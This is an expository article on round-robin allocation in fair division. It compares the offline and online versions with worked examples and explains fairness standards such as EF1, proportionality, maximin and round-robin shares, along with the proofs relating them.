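# Round-robin allocation of indivisible goods: fairness guarantees of the offline and online versions

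## Two ways of taking turns

Round-robin allocation is a procedure in which people take turns in a fixed order to share out indivisible items or make a series of joint decisions. Economists and computer scientists study it in fair division, the theory of how people with equal claims can divide what they hold in common, and in social choice, the theory of collective decisions. It requires no money or bargaining, only an order of turns, which the participants can draw by lot. The offline version applies when all the items or decisions are known from the start, and the online version applies when they arrive one at a time.

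Heirs dividing the furniture of a parent's house can use the offline version, because they can see every piece before anyone chooses. On her turn, each heir takes the remaining piece she likes best. Chernulich and Yenmez (2026), in *Who Picks First?*, give heirlooms, jointly bought furniture and shared season tickets as typical cases, and point out that the items rarely divide equally among the people sharing them. For example, a Premier League football club plays 19 home league games, so two, three or four fans who share a season ticket cannot split them equally.

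Friends who go out together every week need the online version. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer, 2025) describes such a group. One friend avoids the park because of a spring allergy, another will not go dancing because of a broken leg, and nobody knows what anybody will want in later weeks. If they take turns, Ann decides where everybody goes this week and Bo decides next week. Ann cannot save her turn for the week when she cares most about the choice.

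### Agents, items and decisions

Let there be n agents, the people or parties with preferences, and T items. Agent i attaches a value vᵢ(g) of zero or more to each item g. Valuations are additive if the value of a set of items S is the sum of the separate values:

uᵢ(S) = sum of vᵢ(g) over all g in S.

Under additivity, an heir who values a sofa at 8 and a lamp at 2 values the pair at 10, whatever else she already has. This excludes items that replace one another and items that are only useful together. Goldberg, Hollender and Tyrovolas (2026) observe in *Equilibria of Round-Robin* that sports teams are an exception, because a second player for the same position adds less than the first. The assumption is useful for turn-taking because an item's value does not depend on what an agent already has or will get later, so she can always name her best remaining item immediately.

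The weekly outing needs a wider model, because everybody shares the result. Conitzer, Freeman and Shah (2016), in *Fair Public Decision Making*, replace the T items with T decisions. Each decision has several options (m of them, where the number is the same throughout), and the group must choose exactly one for everybody. Agent i values option c of decision t at vᵢᵗ(c), and her utility from a whole series of choices o = (o¹, …, oᵀ) is again a sum:

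uᵢ(o) = vᵢ¹(o¹) + … + vᵢᵀ(oᵀ).

In one example, a couple, Alice and Bob, go to dinner and then to a film. Alice likes Italian food and dislikes Indian, and Bob's tastes are the reverse, so if dinner were the only decision, one of them would be disappointed. Because they also have to choose a film, Bob can accept Italian food in return for picking it.

Dividing items is a special case of making decisions. Each item g becomes a decision with n options, one per possible recipient. The option "agent i gets g" is worth vᵢ(g) to agent i and nothing to anyone else. For example, if Ann, Bo and Cy value an armchair at 8, 5 and 1, the decision about who gets it has three options, worth (8, 0, 0), (0, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Choosing an option allocates the item, so an agent's utility from all T decisions is the total value of the items she receives.

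The translation requires a convention for items that an agent values at 0, because she does not care who gets them. Usually, the agent whose turn it is takes the item.

Because of this translation, any guarantee that holds for all decisions also holds for items, and any counterexample with items is also a counterexample for decisions. The reverse inferences fail because a decision, such as which restaurant to choose, can please several agents at once, while an item in this model can please only the agent who receives it.

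### The two procedures

*The Leximin Approach for a Sequence of Collective Decisions* (Kahana and Hazon, 2023) defines both versions of round-robin for decisions. Both start from a fixed order of the n agents. An agent's best-case value for a decision is the value she assigns to her favourite option in it.

Offline round-robin, with all T decisions open to view from the start, runs as follows:

1. Mark every decision as open and set the turn counter k to 1.
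2. Give turn k to the agent in place 1 + ((k − 1) mod n) of the order.
3. This agent compares her best-case values for all the open decisions and claims the decision where hers is highest.
4. She settles that decision with her favourite option, and it closes.
5. If any decision is still open, raise k by 1 and go back to step 2.

Online round-robin, with decisions arriving one at a time, is shorter:

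1. When decision t arrives, give it to the agent in place 1 + ((t − 1) mod n) of the order.
2. She settles it with her favourite option.
3. The choice is final. Wait for decision t + 1, until all T have arrived.

For items, settling a decision simply means taking the item.

On an offline turn, an agent chooses which decision to claim and which option to pick in it. On an online turn, she chooses only the option, because the arrival order has already determined whose decision it is. With two agents, the one who starts controls decisions 1, 3, 5 and so on, whatever the agents' preferences. The offline version also requires more information, since agents must be able to compare every open decision, while the online version needs only one agent's favourite among the options now in front of her. Conitzer and colleagues, who study only the offline problem, describe the online one as having to commit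 to each outcome before seeing any later decision.

Both versions hand out the same number of turns. Every agent gets at least p turns, where p is T/n rounded down, and if T is not a multiple of n, the agents at the front of the order get one more. A cycle is n consecutive turns, one per agent. With three fans and 19 games, p is 6. Six full cycles use up 18 games, and the fan who picked first also picks last and ends with seven.

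Many papers on drafts call a cycle a round, while Kahana and Hazon use "round" for a single decision. The word "online" is more likely to mislead. Goldberg and colleagues use "online round-robin" for a live draft, in which each team sees the earlier picks before making its own, rather than a procedure in which agents send their preferences to a server that makes all the picks. In their model every player is available from the beginning, so a live draft is offline by Kahana and Hazon's definition.

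### Ann and Bo divide six items

A small example shows how much the two versions can differ. Ann and Bo divide six items, which in the online version arrive in the order g1 to g6. An agent who likes several items equally takes the earliest of them.

| | g1 | g2 | g3 | g4 | g5 | g6 | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's value | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Bo's value | 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 30 |

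In the offline version with Bo first, Bo values g2, g4 and g6 equally at 9 and takes the earliest, g2. Ann values g4 and g6 at 10 each and takes g4. Bo then takes g6. The remaining items are worth nothing to Ann, so she takes g1 by the tie rule. Bo takes g3 for a value of 1, and Ann gets g5. Ann ends with a total value of 10 and Bo with 19.

In the online version, neither Ann nor Bo chooses an item. If Ann is first, she gets g1 because it arrived first, Bo gets g2 because it arrived second, and they continue to alternate. The table shows every step of all four runs. The number in brackets is the item's value to the agent who gets it.

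| Turn | Offline, Bo first | Offline, Ann first | Online, Ann first | Online, Bo first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bo: g2 (9) | Ann: g2 (10) | Ann: g1 (0) | Bo: g1 (1) |
| 2 | Ann: g4 (10) | Bo: g4 (9) | Bo: g2 (9) | Ann: g2 (10) |
| 3 | Bo: g6 (9) | Ann: g6 (10) | Ann: g3 (0) | Bo: g3 (1) |
| 4 | Ann: g1 (0) | Bo: g1 (1) | Bo: g4 (9) | Ann: g4 (10) |
| 5 | Bo: g3 (1) | Ann: g3 (0) | Ann: g5 (0) | Bo: g5 (1) |
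| 6 | Ann: g5 (0) | Bo: g5 (1) | Bo: g6 (9) | Ann: g6 (10) |
| **Total** | **Ann 10, Bo 19** | **Ann 20, Bo 11** | **Ann 0, Bo 27** | **Ann 30, Bo 3** |

Offline, whichever agent goes first gets two of the three valuable items, and the other is still sure of one. Online, whichever agent goes first gets none of them, because all three happen to arrive on even-numbered turns. With the same items and preferences, Ann's total is therefore 0 or 30 depending on a coin toss.

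The arrival order causes the damage, since each agent has three turns in every column. If the same items arrive in the order g2, g4, g6, g1, g3, g5, online round-robin gives Ann 20 and Bo 11 when Ann is first, and Ann 10 and Bo 19 when Bo is first, the same as the offline totals. Reordering the items does not affect the offline version, except that the tie rule may give an agent a different one of several equally good items.

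All four runs take it for granted that Ann and Bo follow their true preferences at every turn.

### Where the procedures come from

Teams in the main North American basketball, ice hockey and American football leagues use the offline version when they take turns picking new players from a common pool. Goldberg and colleagues give 100 million dollars as a very conservative estimate of the value of the contracts at stake in a single basketball draft. *Axiomatic Characterizations of Draft Rules* (2022) defines a draft rule as a priority order that repeats indefinitely, with each agent taking her favourite remaining object on her turn, which is offline round-robin for items. Offline round-robin is a type of picking sequence, a list fixed in advance that specifies who picks at each step. *Comparing the Fairness of Recursively Balanced Picking Sequences* (2025) notes that picking sequences are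 appealing partly because agents reveal only their picks, not their full valuations.

In the mid-1990s, Harvard Business School adopted a relative of round-robin to allocate about 9,000 places in elective courses among some 900 students a year. *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem* (Budish and Cantillon, 2010) describes how a computer picks one course per turn for each student from her submitted ranking, with the order of students reversing after every cycle. Taking turns is also among the simplest ways to divide property in divorces and estates, though some families have preferred more elaborate methods. The eight grandchildren in *The Fair and Efficient Division of the Winsor Family Silver* divided their heirlooms through a market with an artificial currency.

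Rotating chairmanships use the same turn order as online round-robin. The Council of the EU passes its presidency among the 27 member states every six months in an order that it sets in advance, so each state holds it once in 13.5 years and must deal with whatever comes up in its half-year. Unlike an agent in round-robin, however, the state holding the presidency must stay neutral rather than favour its own preferences. In *Perpetual Voting*, Lackner and Maly (2021) describe a closer match, which they call Rotating Dictator. Voters face a series of decisions, and the voter whose turn it is gets one of the options she approves of, whatever the others think. This is online round-robin for voters who only approve or disapprove of options.

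### Borda valuations of a decision

Ann and Bo's numbers were arbitrary, and the model does not restrict them. People often find it easier to rank options than to put a number on each. When people only rank the options, Kahana and Hazon turn each ranking into numbers with the Borda scoring rule from voting theory, which values an option at the number of options ranked below it. With m options, the favourite is worth m − 1, the next m − 2, and so on down to 0. Here are Ann's and Bo's Borda valuations for one week's choice among four restaurants.

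| Restaurant | Ann's rank | Ann's value | Bo's rank | Bo's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Thai | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Curry | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Sushi | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

On Ann's turn, the friends eat pizza, which is worth 3 to her and 1 to Bo. On Bo's turn, they eat sushi, which is worth 3 to Bo and 0 to Ann. Neither would pick the Thai restaurant, although both rank it second.

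Under this restriction, an agent's best-case value is m − 1 in every decision, so a turn is worth the same to her in any week. She therefore gains nothing in that turn from being able to choose which decision to claim, and this ability is the only difference between the offline and online versions.

Borda scores have a second use in this field, which is easy to confuse with the first. When items are being divided, an agent may rank all T items once, so that her best item is worth T − 1, the next T − 2, and the worst 0. With six items, a turn is worth 5 to her if it falls on her favourite and 0 if it falls on her least favourite. It therefore matters a great deal which item a turn falls on, as it did for Ann.

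Translating items into decisions does not make the two uses equivalent. In the decision "who gets g", an agent values one option at vᵢ(g) and the other n − 1 options at 0. Borda valuations of a decision allow only one option worth 0, so with three or more agents the two patterns never match, and with two agents they match only if every item is worth exactly 1 to both. A theorem about friends who rank the restaurants each week therefore does not apply to heirs who rank the furniture from best to worst.

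## Standards for a fair share

In the first offline run, Ann gets 10 and Bo gets 19, but each number is on a personal scale. Ten points may mean more to Ann than 19 mean to Bo, so the gap alone does not show that Ann has a complaint. The usual fairness standards therefore judge an agent's bundle only by her own valuation. *(1-ε)-MMS Allocations* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes envy-based standards, which compare her bundle with the other agents' bundles, from share-based standards, which compare it with a personal benchmark that she can work out before the division begins.

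### Envy

An allocation of items gives each agent i a bundle Aᵢ, and the n bundles together contain all T items. The allocation is envy-free if, for all agents i and j,

uᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(Aⱼ).

An allocation is envy-free if no agent prefers another agent's bundle to her own. This is often impossible with indivisible goods. If two agents want the same single item, the one who doesn't get it envies the other. *Exploring Relations among Fairness Notions in Discrete Fair Division* (Garg and Sharma, 2025) gives the example of five identical goods for two agents. The fairest possible split is three and two, but the agent with two goods still envies the agent with three.

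Envy-freeness up to one good (EF1) excuses envy of this kind. For all i and j, either i does not envy j, or j's bundle contains some item g such that

uᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(Aⱼ) − vᵢ(g).

The agent with two goods now has no complaint, because removing one good from the other bundle also leaves two. The removal is hypothetical, so nobody loses a good. EF1 can still permit a lot of envy, since g may be the best item in the bundle. For example, a division is EF1 if one heir gets a teaspoon and her brother gets an identical teaspoon and a house.

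Neither condition applies to a decision that everybody shares. If Alice and Bob go out for Italian food, Alice has no reason to envy Bob's dinner because, as Conitzer and colleagues point out, she would be eating the same food if they traded places. Aziz, Suksompong and colleagues (2021) describe envy in *Fairness Concepts for Indivisible Items with Externalities* as the wish to swap bundles, and a shared decision has no separate bundles.

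Ebadian, Freeman and Shah (2024), in *Harm Ratio*, agree that envy is "vacuous" for shared decisions, but they think that dropping it also loses the complaint that one particular person had too much say. In their substitute, agent i has a justified complaint about agent j if some other outcome would more than double i's utility and leave everyone except j at least as well off. With items, envy always justifies such a complaint, because if i prefers j's bundle to her own, giving her both bundles more than doubles her utility and hurts only j. An outcome without complaints is therefore at least as hard to find as an envy-free one. Conitzer and colleagues instead use share-based standards for shared decisions.

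### The proportional share

Let bᵢᵗ be agent i's best-case value in decision t, which for an item is simply the item's value to her. If she settled everything herself, she would get the sum of all T best-case values. Her proportional share is one n-th of that sum:

Propᵢ = (bᵢ¹ + … + bᵢᵀ) / n.

An outcome o satisfies proportionality (Prop) if uᵢ(o) ≥ Propᵢ for every agent i. *Algorithmic Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items* (2022) credits the idea to the mathematician Hugo Steinhaus, who proposed it in 1948. Heidari, Kaviani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improved Maximin Share Guarantee for Additive Valuations* that a higher benchmark could not always be met. If all n agents value the items alike, the values of their bundles add up to one common total, so they cannot all get more than one n-th of it.

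Often no allocation gives every agent even one n-th of their value for all the items. With one item and two agents, each agent's proportional share is half the item's value, but one of them gets nothing. The problem can persist with more items. Ann and Bo each value the six items at 30 in total, so each has a proportional share of 15. Ann needs at least two of the three valuable items to reach 15. That leaves Bo with at most one valuable item and the three small ones, worth at most 12 to him in total, so no division of the six items satisfies Prop.

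With shared decisions, Prop can also be too easy to satisfy. Suppose Ann values her favourite restaurant at 10 and her least favourite at 6. Her proportional share of a single evening with Bo is 5, so any restaurant satisfies it. Aziz and colleagues correct this with the general fair share, which is the value of an agent's worst option plus 1/n of the gap between worst and best. For Ann's evening, this is 6 + 4/2 = 8. The two benchmarks are equal whenever the worst option is worth 0, as it is for items and for Borda valuations of a decision.

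Conitzer and colleagues relax Prop in the same spirit as EF1. An outcome is proportional up to one (Prop1) if for every agent i there is a decision t such that

uᵢ(o) − vᵢᵗ(oᵗ) + bᵢᵗ ≥ Propᵢ.

The left-hand side is the utility she would have if decision t alone changed to her favourite option. For items, *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (2022) gives the simpler condition that some item g outside her bundle satisfies uᵢ(Aᵢ) + vᵢ(g) ≥ Propᵢ. An outcome satisfies half of Prop1 if, for each agent i, one such change would give her at least Propᵢ/2.

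### Maximin, round-robin and pessimistic shares

Another way to relax Prop is to lower the benchmark itself. For the maximin share (MMS), an agent imagines dividing everything into n parts and receiving the worst of them, so she makes the worst part as good as she can:

The maximin share of agent i, written MMSᵢ, is the highest value that the least valuable part can have for agent i when the goods are divided into n parts P₁, …, Pₙ. The value of a part Pⱼ to agent i is the sum of bᵢᵗ over the goods t in Pⱼ.

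When the parts consist of decisions, the agent chooses the outcome of every decision in the worst part and counts the other decisions as worth zero. The economist Eric Budish introduced this share in 2011, building on earlier work by Hervé Moulin.

Two agents can always both get their maximin shares if one divides the items into two parts and the other chooses. With three or more agents, such a division may not exist. *Improved Impossibility Bounds for Maximin Share Allocations* (2026) constructs a case with four agents and eleven goods in which no division gives every agent more than 20/21 of her maximin share. However, some division always gives every agent at least 7/9 of her maximin share. In November 2026, Lin and colleagues proved that the largest fraction that can always be guaranteed tends to 1 as the number of agents grows. Uriel Feige and Grinberg independently proved the same result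 for goods.

Conitzer and colleagues proposed two further shares that are closer to what people can expect from taking turns. Sort agent i's best-case values from highest to lowest and call them bᵢ(1) ≥ bᵢ(2) ≥ … ≥ bᵢ(T). Her round-robin share (RRS) is

RRSᵢ = bᵢ(n) + bᵢ(2n) + … + bᵢ(pn),

where p is again T/n rounded down. This is her utility in offline round-robin if she comes last in the order, the others always claim exactly what she wants most, and she gets nothing from the decisions they settle. On her first turn she then has her n-th best decision, on her second turn her 2n-th best, and so on.

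Her pessimistic proportional share (PPS) is the sum of her p lowest best-case values:

PPSᵢ = bᵢ(T − p + 1) + … + bᵢ(T).

The agent still settles p decisions as she likes, but an opponent chooses which ones. An outcome satisfies MMS, RRS or PPS if every agent's utility is at least her corresponding share.

Here are the four shares for Ann and Bo, with n = 2, T = 6 and p = 3.

| | Values, sorted | Prop | MMS | RRS | PPS |
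|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10, 10, 10, 0, 0, 0 | 30/2 = 15 | 10 | 10 + 0 + 0 = 10 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Bo | 9, 9, 9, 1, 1, 1 | 30/2 = 15 | 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12 | 9 + 1 + 1 = 11 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |

Prop, RRS and PPS require only sorting and adding, but the maximin share requires finding the best division of the items. With two parts, one part has at most one of the three valuable items, so Ann's worse part is worth at most 10. Bo can add all three small items to the weaker part, which makes it worth 12 against 18 for the other. Lin and colleagues note that finding the best division is NP-hard, which means that probably no method stays fast as the list grows.

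### Pareto optimality

Pareto optimality concerns waste rather than fairness. An outcome o is Pareto optimal if no other outcome makes some agent better off without making another worse off. Formally, no outcome o′ has uᵢ(o′) ≥ uᵢ(o) for every agent i and uᵢ(o′) > uᵢ(o) for at least one. A Pareto optimal outcome can still be very unequal. For example, giving all six items to Bo, who values each of them, is Pareto optimal because giving Ann any item would make him worse off.

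### The four outcomes of Ann and Bo

The next table shows whether each of the four runs of the example meets each standard. Where an outcome fails a fairness standard, the table also lists the agent for whom it fails.

| | Offline, Bo first | Offline, Ann first | Online, Ann first | Online, Bo first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities | Ann 10, Bo 19 | Ann 20, Bo 11 | Ann 0, Bo 27 | Ann 30, Bo 3 |
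| Envy-free | Fails (Ann) | Fails (Bo) | Fails (Ann) | Fails (Bo) |
| EF1 | Passes | Passes | Fails (Ann) | Fails (Bo) |
| Prop | Fails (Ann) | Fails (Bo) | Fails (Ann) | Fails (Bo) |
| Prop1 | Passes | Passes | Fails (Ann) | Fails (Bo) |
| MMS | Passes | Fails (Bo) | Fails (Ann) | Fails (Bo) |
| RRS | Passes | Passes | Fails (Ann) | Fails (Bo) |
| PPS | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Pareto optimal | No | No | No | Yes |

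Both offline outcomes satisfy EF1, Prop1 and RRS. When Bo picks first, Ann values her own bundle at 10 and Bo's at 20, or 10 without one of its valuable items. One more valuable item would bring her to 20, above her proportional share of 15, and her 10 equals her round-robin share. When Ann picks first, Bo values his own bundle at 11 and Ann's at 19, or 10 without one of its valuable items. One more valuable item would bring him to 20, also above his proportional share of 15, and his 11 equals his round-robin share. But 11 is 1 less than his maximin share, so offline round-robin does not guarantee MMS.

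Each online outcome fails the same three standards for one agent. If Ann goes first, her bundle is worth 0 to her, and she values Bo's at 30, or 20 without one item. One more item would bring her only to 10, below her proportional share of 15. Her bundle is also worth less than her round-robin share of 10. If Bo goes first, his bundle is worth 3 to him, and he values Ann's at 27, or 18 without one item. One more item would bring him only to 12, below his proportional share of 15, and his bundle is worth less than his round-robin share of 11.

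The bottom row has little to do with fairness. In both offline outcomes, Ann holds small items that are worth nothing to her and 1 each to Bo, so she could give them to him without losing any value. When Ann goes first, this would also raise Bo's total from 11 to 12 and give him his maximin share. The same waste occurs online when Ann goes first. Only the outcome that leaves Bo with 3 is Pareto optimal, because every item he could gain there is worth 10 to Ann.

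### High-valued and low-valued decisions

PPS is the only fairness standard that both online outcomes meet. Ann's 0 and Bo's 3 exactly equal their pessimistic proportional shares because the arrival order left each of them with the three items they valued least, the same items the imaginary opponent in the definition would assign them.

RRS includes some of an agent's more important decisions, since its first term is her n-th highest value, while PPS covers only the p decisions at the bottom of her list. If Bo valued g2, g4 and g6 at 90 each instead of 9, his RRS would rise from 11 to 92, but his PPS would still be 3. The gap between the two shares depends on how much an agent's best-case values differ. If they all equal some number b, both shares equal p times b.

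RRS also has a weakness, because it ignores an agent's n − 1 highest values. If Ann valued g2 at 1,000, her proportional share would be 510, but her round-robin share would still be 10. An outcome that gave her nothing would satisfy Prop1 for her, since adding g2 alone would take her past 510. Kahana and Hazon criticise both standards for this weakness when one decision matters far more than the rest, and propose another standard, Max-Possible-Prop, to address it.

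### Which standards imply which

The four shares always come in the same order. For every agent with an additive valuation,

PPSᵢ ≤ RRSᵢ ≤ MMSᵢ ≤ Propᵢ.

An outcome that satisfies Prop also satisfies MMS, one that satisfies MMS also satisfies RRS, and one that satisfies RRS also satisfies PPS. Each implication has a short proof.

- **MMSᵢ ≤ Propᵢ.** However agent i divides the decisions into n parts, the parts add up to n times Propᵢ. The worst part cannot be worth more than the average, which is Propᵢ.
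- **RRSᵢ ≤ MMSᵢ.** Let her deal out the decisions like cards, from the highest best-case value to the lowest, to n parts in turn. The k-th decision in any part is among her top kn, so it is worth at least bᵢ(kn). Every part is then worth at least bᵢ(n) + bᵢ(2n) + … + bᵢ(pn), which is RRSᵢ. The best possible division has a worst part at least as good.
- **PPSᵢ ≤ RRSᵢ.** Both are sums of p best-case values, and PPSᵢ uses the p lowest.

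Envy-based standards connect to this order only when the group is dividing items. If agent i envies nobody, then adding up uᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(Aⱼ) over all n agents j shows that n times her utility is at least her value for everything, so she has her proportional share. Conitzer and colleagues use the same addition to prove that EF1 implies Prop1. Under EF1, every other agent j has an item gⱼ such that uᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(Aⱼ) − vᵢ(gⱼ). (If a bundle is empty, a worthless dummy item can stand in for gⱼ.) Let X be the set of these n − 1 items. Adding up the inequalities and dividing by n gives

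uᵢ(Aᵢ) + uᵢ(X)/n ≥ Propᵢ.

The best item in X is worth at least the average of the n − 1 items, which is at least uᵢ(X)/n. Adding that one item to agent i's bundle therefore brings her to her proportional share.

EF1 also implies PPS. Any p items are worth at least PPSᵢ to agent i, so if her bundle is worth less than that, it has fewer than p items and another agent has more than p. The other agent's bundle still has at least p items after any one item is removed, so she values it more than her own, which contradicts EF1. The round-robin share is harder to guarantee. Conitzer and colleagues show that EF1 guarantees n/(2n − 1) of it, which is two thirds for two agents and falls towards one half as n grows.

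RRS implies half of Prop1, for decisions as well as items. Each term bᵢ(kn) of the round-robin share is at least as large as each of the next n values on the sorted list, and so at least as large as their average. Adding up the terms shows that RRSᵢ is at least one n-th of everything ranked below place n. The top value, bᵢ(1), is at least one n-th of the first n values. Together,

RRSᵢ + bᵢ(1) ≥ Propᵢ,

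so at least one of the two numbers on the left is Propᵢ/2 or more. Now take an agent who has her round-robin share, and change her most valuable decision to her favourite option if it is not already settled that way. Her utility is then at least RRSᵢ, because the change cannot hurt her, and at least bᵢ(1), because she now gets that value in full. Whichever of the two is larger, she has at least half her proportional share.

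RRS does not imply full Prop1, even for items. Conitzer and colleagues prove that the implication holds only when there are at most 4n − 2 items, which for two agents means six. In their seven-item counterexample, one agent values the items at 5, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1. Her round-robin share is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, so the first item alone satisfies RRS. Her proportional share is 7.5, and a second item would bring her only to 7, so the same bundle fails Prop1. Garg and Sharma, who compared 22 fairness standards pair by pair, show that MMS does imply Prop1 for items with additive valuations. Her maximin share in this example is 7, so a bundle worth 5 would not satisfy MMS.

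Conversely, Prop1 does not guarantee any positive fraction of RRS or PPS. Conitzer and colleagues show this with two agents and two decisions. Each decision has one option worth 1 to the first agent and 0 to the second, and another option with these values reversed. If both decisions favor the first agent, the utilities are 2 and 0, although the second agent's proportional, round-robin and pessimistic proportional shares are all 1. The outcome still satisfies Prop1 because changing either decision would raise the second agent's utility to 1.

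Garg and Sharma define Prop1 slightly more strictly: the extra item must take an agent above her proportional share, not just up to it. This outcome would fail their version, but a small change to the numbers makes it pass. If the second agent values her favourite options at 3 and 1, her proportional share is 2 and both her other shares are 1. She still has nothing, but changing the first decision would take her to 3, which is above her proportional share.

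## Picking items when all are known in advance

Offline round-robin satisfies EF1 when valuations are additive and each agent takes her best remaining item on every turn. The proof compares two agents pick by pick. A similar argument shows how much each position in the order is worth, and why some natural ways of compensating agents who pick late achieve little.

### The EF1 proof

Let Ann and Bo be any two of the n agents, and suppose Ann compares her bundle with Bo's. Let x₁, x₂, … be Ann's picks in order, let y₁, y₂, … be Bo's, and let v be Ann's valuation.

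If Ann comes before Bo in the order, Bo's item from each cycle is still available when she picks in that cycle. Therefore v(x₁) ≥ v(y₁), v(x₂) ≥ v(y₂), and so on. Ann has at least as many items as Bo, so adding these inequalities shows that she does not envy him at all.

If Bo comes before Ann, set aside his first pick, y₁. Ann made her first pick before Bo made his second, her second before he made his third, and so on. Each time, she could have taken the item that he took next. Therefore

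v(x₁) ≥ v(y₂), v(x₂) ≥ v(y₃), v(x₃) ≥ v(y₄), …

Bo has at most one more item than Ann, so she has a pick to set against everything in his bundle except y₁. Adding up the inequalities gives

u(Ann's bundle) ≥ u(Bo's bundle) − v(y₁),

which is the EF1 condition.

When Bo goes first in the offline run of the six-item example, he picks g2 first. With g2 set aside, Ann compares g4 with g6 (10 against 10) and g1 with g3 (0 against 0), and has g5 left over.

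Removing Bo's first pick would end every other agent's envy of Bo, whereas under EF1 each envious agent could choose a different item to remove. Since EF1 implies Prop1 for items, offline round-robin also satisfies Prop1.

Each inequality in the proof compares the values of two items, so the proof depends only on Ann's ranking. If she ranks the sofa above the lamp, it doesn't matter how much more she values it. The allocation is therefore EF1 for every additive valuation consistent with the rankings, and heirs can give an executor ranked lists without assigning a value to each item.

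### When the values do not add up

The last step uses additivity to turn comparisons between items into a comparison between bundles. This step can fail when items are substitutes or complements, and the allocation may not be EF1 even with only two agents.

Suppose Ann and Bo pick teams from three goalkeepers and three outfield players. Ann values each goalkeeper alone at 10 and each outfield player at 9, but she needs only one goalkeeper, so a second or third adds nothing. Bo ranks the outfield players above the goalkeepers. If Ann picks by the players' separate values, she gets all three goalkeepers, who are together worth 10 to her. Bo gets the three outfield players, who would be worth 18 to Ann even with any one of them removed.

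Items that are worth more together cause the same problem. Suppose Ann values three vases at 2 each. She values a teapot, a milk jug and a sugar bowl at 1 each by themselves, but any two or all three of them at 10 in total. She picks the three vases, which are worth 6 to her. If Bo picks the tea set, removing one piece still leaves him with a bundle that she values at 10.

Ann can avoid the surplus goalkeepers by picking, on each turn, the item that adds the most value to what she already has. Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Round-Robin Beyond Additive Agents*, study this rule for submodular valuations, in which an item never adds more to a larger bundle than to a smaller one. They prove that each agent's bundle is then worth at least half as much to her as any other agent's bundle minus one item. The rule does not help with the tea set, because the set's first piece always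 adds less than another vase.

Amanatidis and colleagues prove that round-robin still gives exact EF1 for some valuations that are not additive, called cancelable valuations. Under these, if one bundle is better than another after both gain the same item, it was already better before. One example is a valuation that adds up item values until the total reaches a cap. All these results assume that agents pick truthfully, and *Revisiting the Fairness of Pure Nash Equilibria of Round-Robin* (2026) shows that exact EF1 can fail when agents misreport strategically.

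### What a place in the order is worth

Write b(1) ≥ b(2) ≥ … ≥ b(T) for one agent's values, from highest to lowest, and suppose that she is in place i. Before her first turn, the others have taken i − 1 items, so at least one of her best i items is still available. Before her second turn, n + i − 1 items have gone, so at least one of her best n + i is left. Continuing in this way, her utility is at least

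b(i) + b(n + i) + b(2n + i) + …,

where the sum runs for as long as the index is at most T. For the agent in last place, this is her round-robin share, and the guarantee extends to shared decisions.

If all agents rank the items in the same order, the agent in place i gets exactly this amount, so no higher guarantee is possible for that place. *A Better-than-e^(1/e) Approximation Algorithm for Nash Social Welfare under Additive Valuations* (2026) notes that when the agents also share the same numerical values, an earlier place is never worth less than a later one.

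For example, suppose three agents divide seven items, and one agent values the items at 20, 12, 9, 8, 5, 4 and 2. Her proportional share is 60/3 = 20.

| Her place | Items she can count on | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| First | Her 1st, 4th and 7th best | 20 + 8 + 2 = 30 |
| Second | Her 2nd and 5th best | 12 + 5 = 17 |
| Third | Her 3rd and 6th best | 9 + 4 = 13 |

The three guarantees average exactly 20. This holds in general, as Bei, Lu and colleagues (2019) show in *The Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods*. If the agents draw the order by lot, each place has probability 1/n. An agent's expected utility is therefore at least the average of the n guarantees. Each of her values b(1), …, b(T) appears in the guarantee of exactly one place, so the average is

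(b(1) + b(2) + … + b(T)) / n,

which is her proportional share.

Once the agents have drawn the order, only the one in first place can be sure of her full proportional share, because she envies nobody. The others may fall short (the 13 in the table is an example). The gap between the first and last guarantees is at most b(1), the value of the agent's best item, because every other term in the first guarantee is at most the corresponding term in the last: b(n + 1) ≤ b(n), b(2n + 1) ≤ b(2n), and so on.

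### Changing the order from cycle to cycle

Round-robin gives the same agent first choice in every cycle. Balanced alternation, the sequence used in the Harvard course allocation, reverses the order after each cycle. With three agents, the order is 1, 2, 3, then 3, 2, 1, then 1, 2, 3.

Both sequences are recursively balanced, which means that at every point, the numbers of turns any two agents have had differ by at most one. A recursively balanced sequence therefore consists of cycles in which each agent picks once, though the order can change between cycles and the last cycle may be incomplete. Celine, Suksompong and Yuen state in *Comparing the Fairness of Recursively Balanced Picking Sequences* that a picking sequence always produces an EF1 division if and only if it is recursively balanced.

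The pick-by-pick proof covers one direction, because each agent still makes her k-th pick before anyone makes a (k + 1)-th. For the other direction, suppose that at some point Bo has had at least two more turns than Ann. Let every agent value each item taken so far at 1 and each later item at 0. Bo then has at least two more valuable items than Ann, so Ann still envies Bo after any one item is removed from Bo's bundle.

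Round-robin and balanced alternation both guarantee EF1, so EF1 does not distinguish them, even though balanced alternation looks fairer. Celine and colleagues compare the recursively balanced sequences by two other measures, the utility of the worst-off agent and the fraction of its maximin share guaranteed to each agent.

#### The worst-off agent

Egalitarian welfare is the utility of the worst-off agent. If all agents have the same valuation, round-robin never gives higher egalitarian welfare than another recursively balanced sequence with the same first cycle. But if their valuations differ, round-robin can give higher egalitarian welfare, even when the agents rank the items identically. In an example from Celine and colleagues, two agents value four items as follows.

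| | g1 | g2 | g3 | g4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

Under round-robin, agent 1 gets g1 and g3 (utility 13) and agent 2 gets g2 and g4 (utility 9). Under balanced alternation, agent 1 gets g1 and g4 (utility 8) and agent 2 gets g2 and g3 (utility 10). Switching to balanced alternation therefore reduces the lowest utility from 9 to 8.

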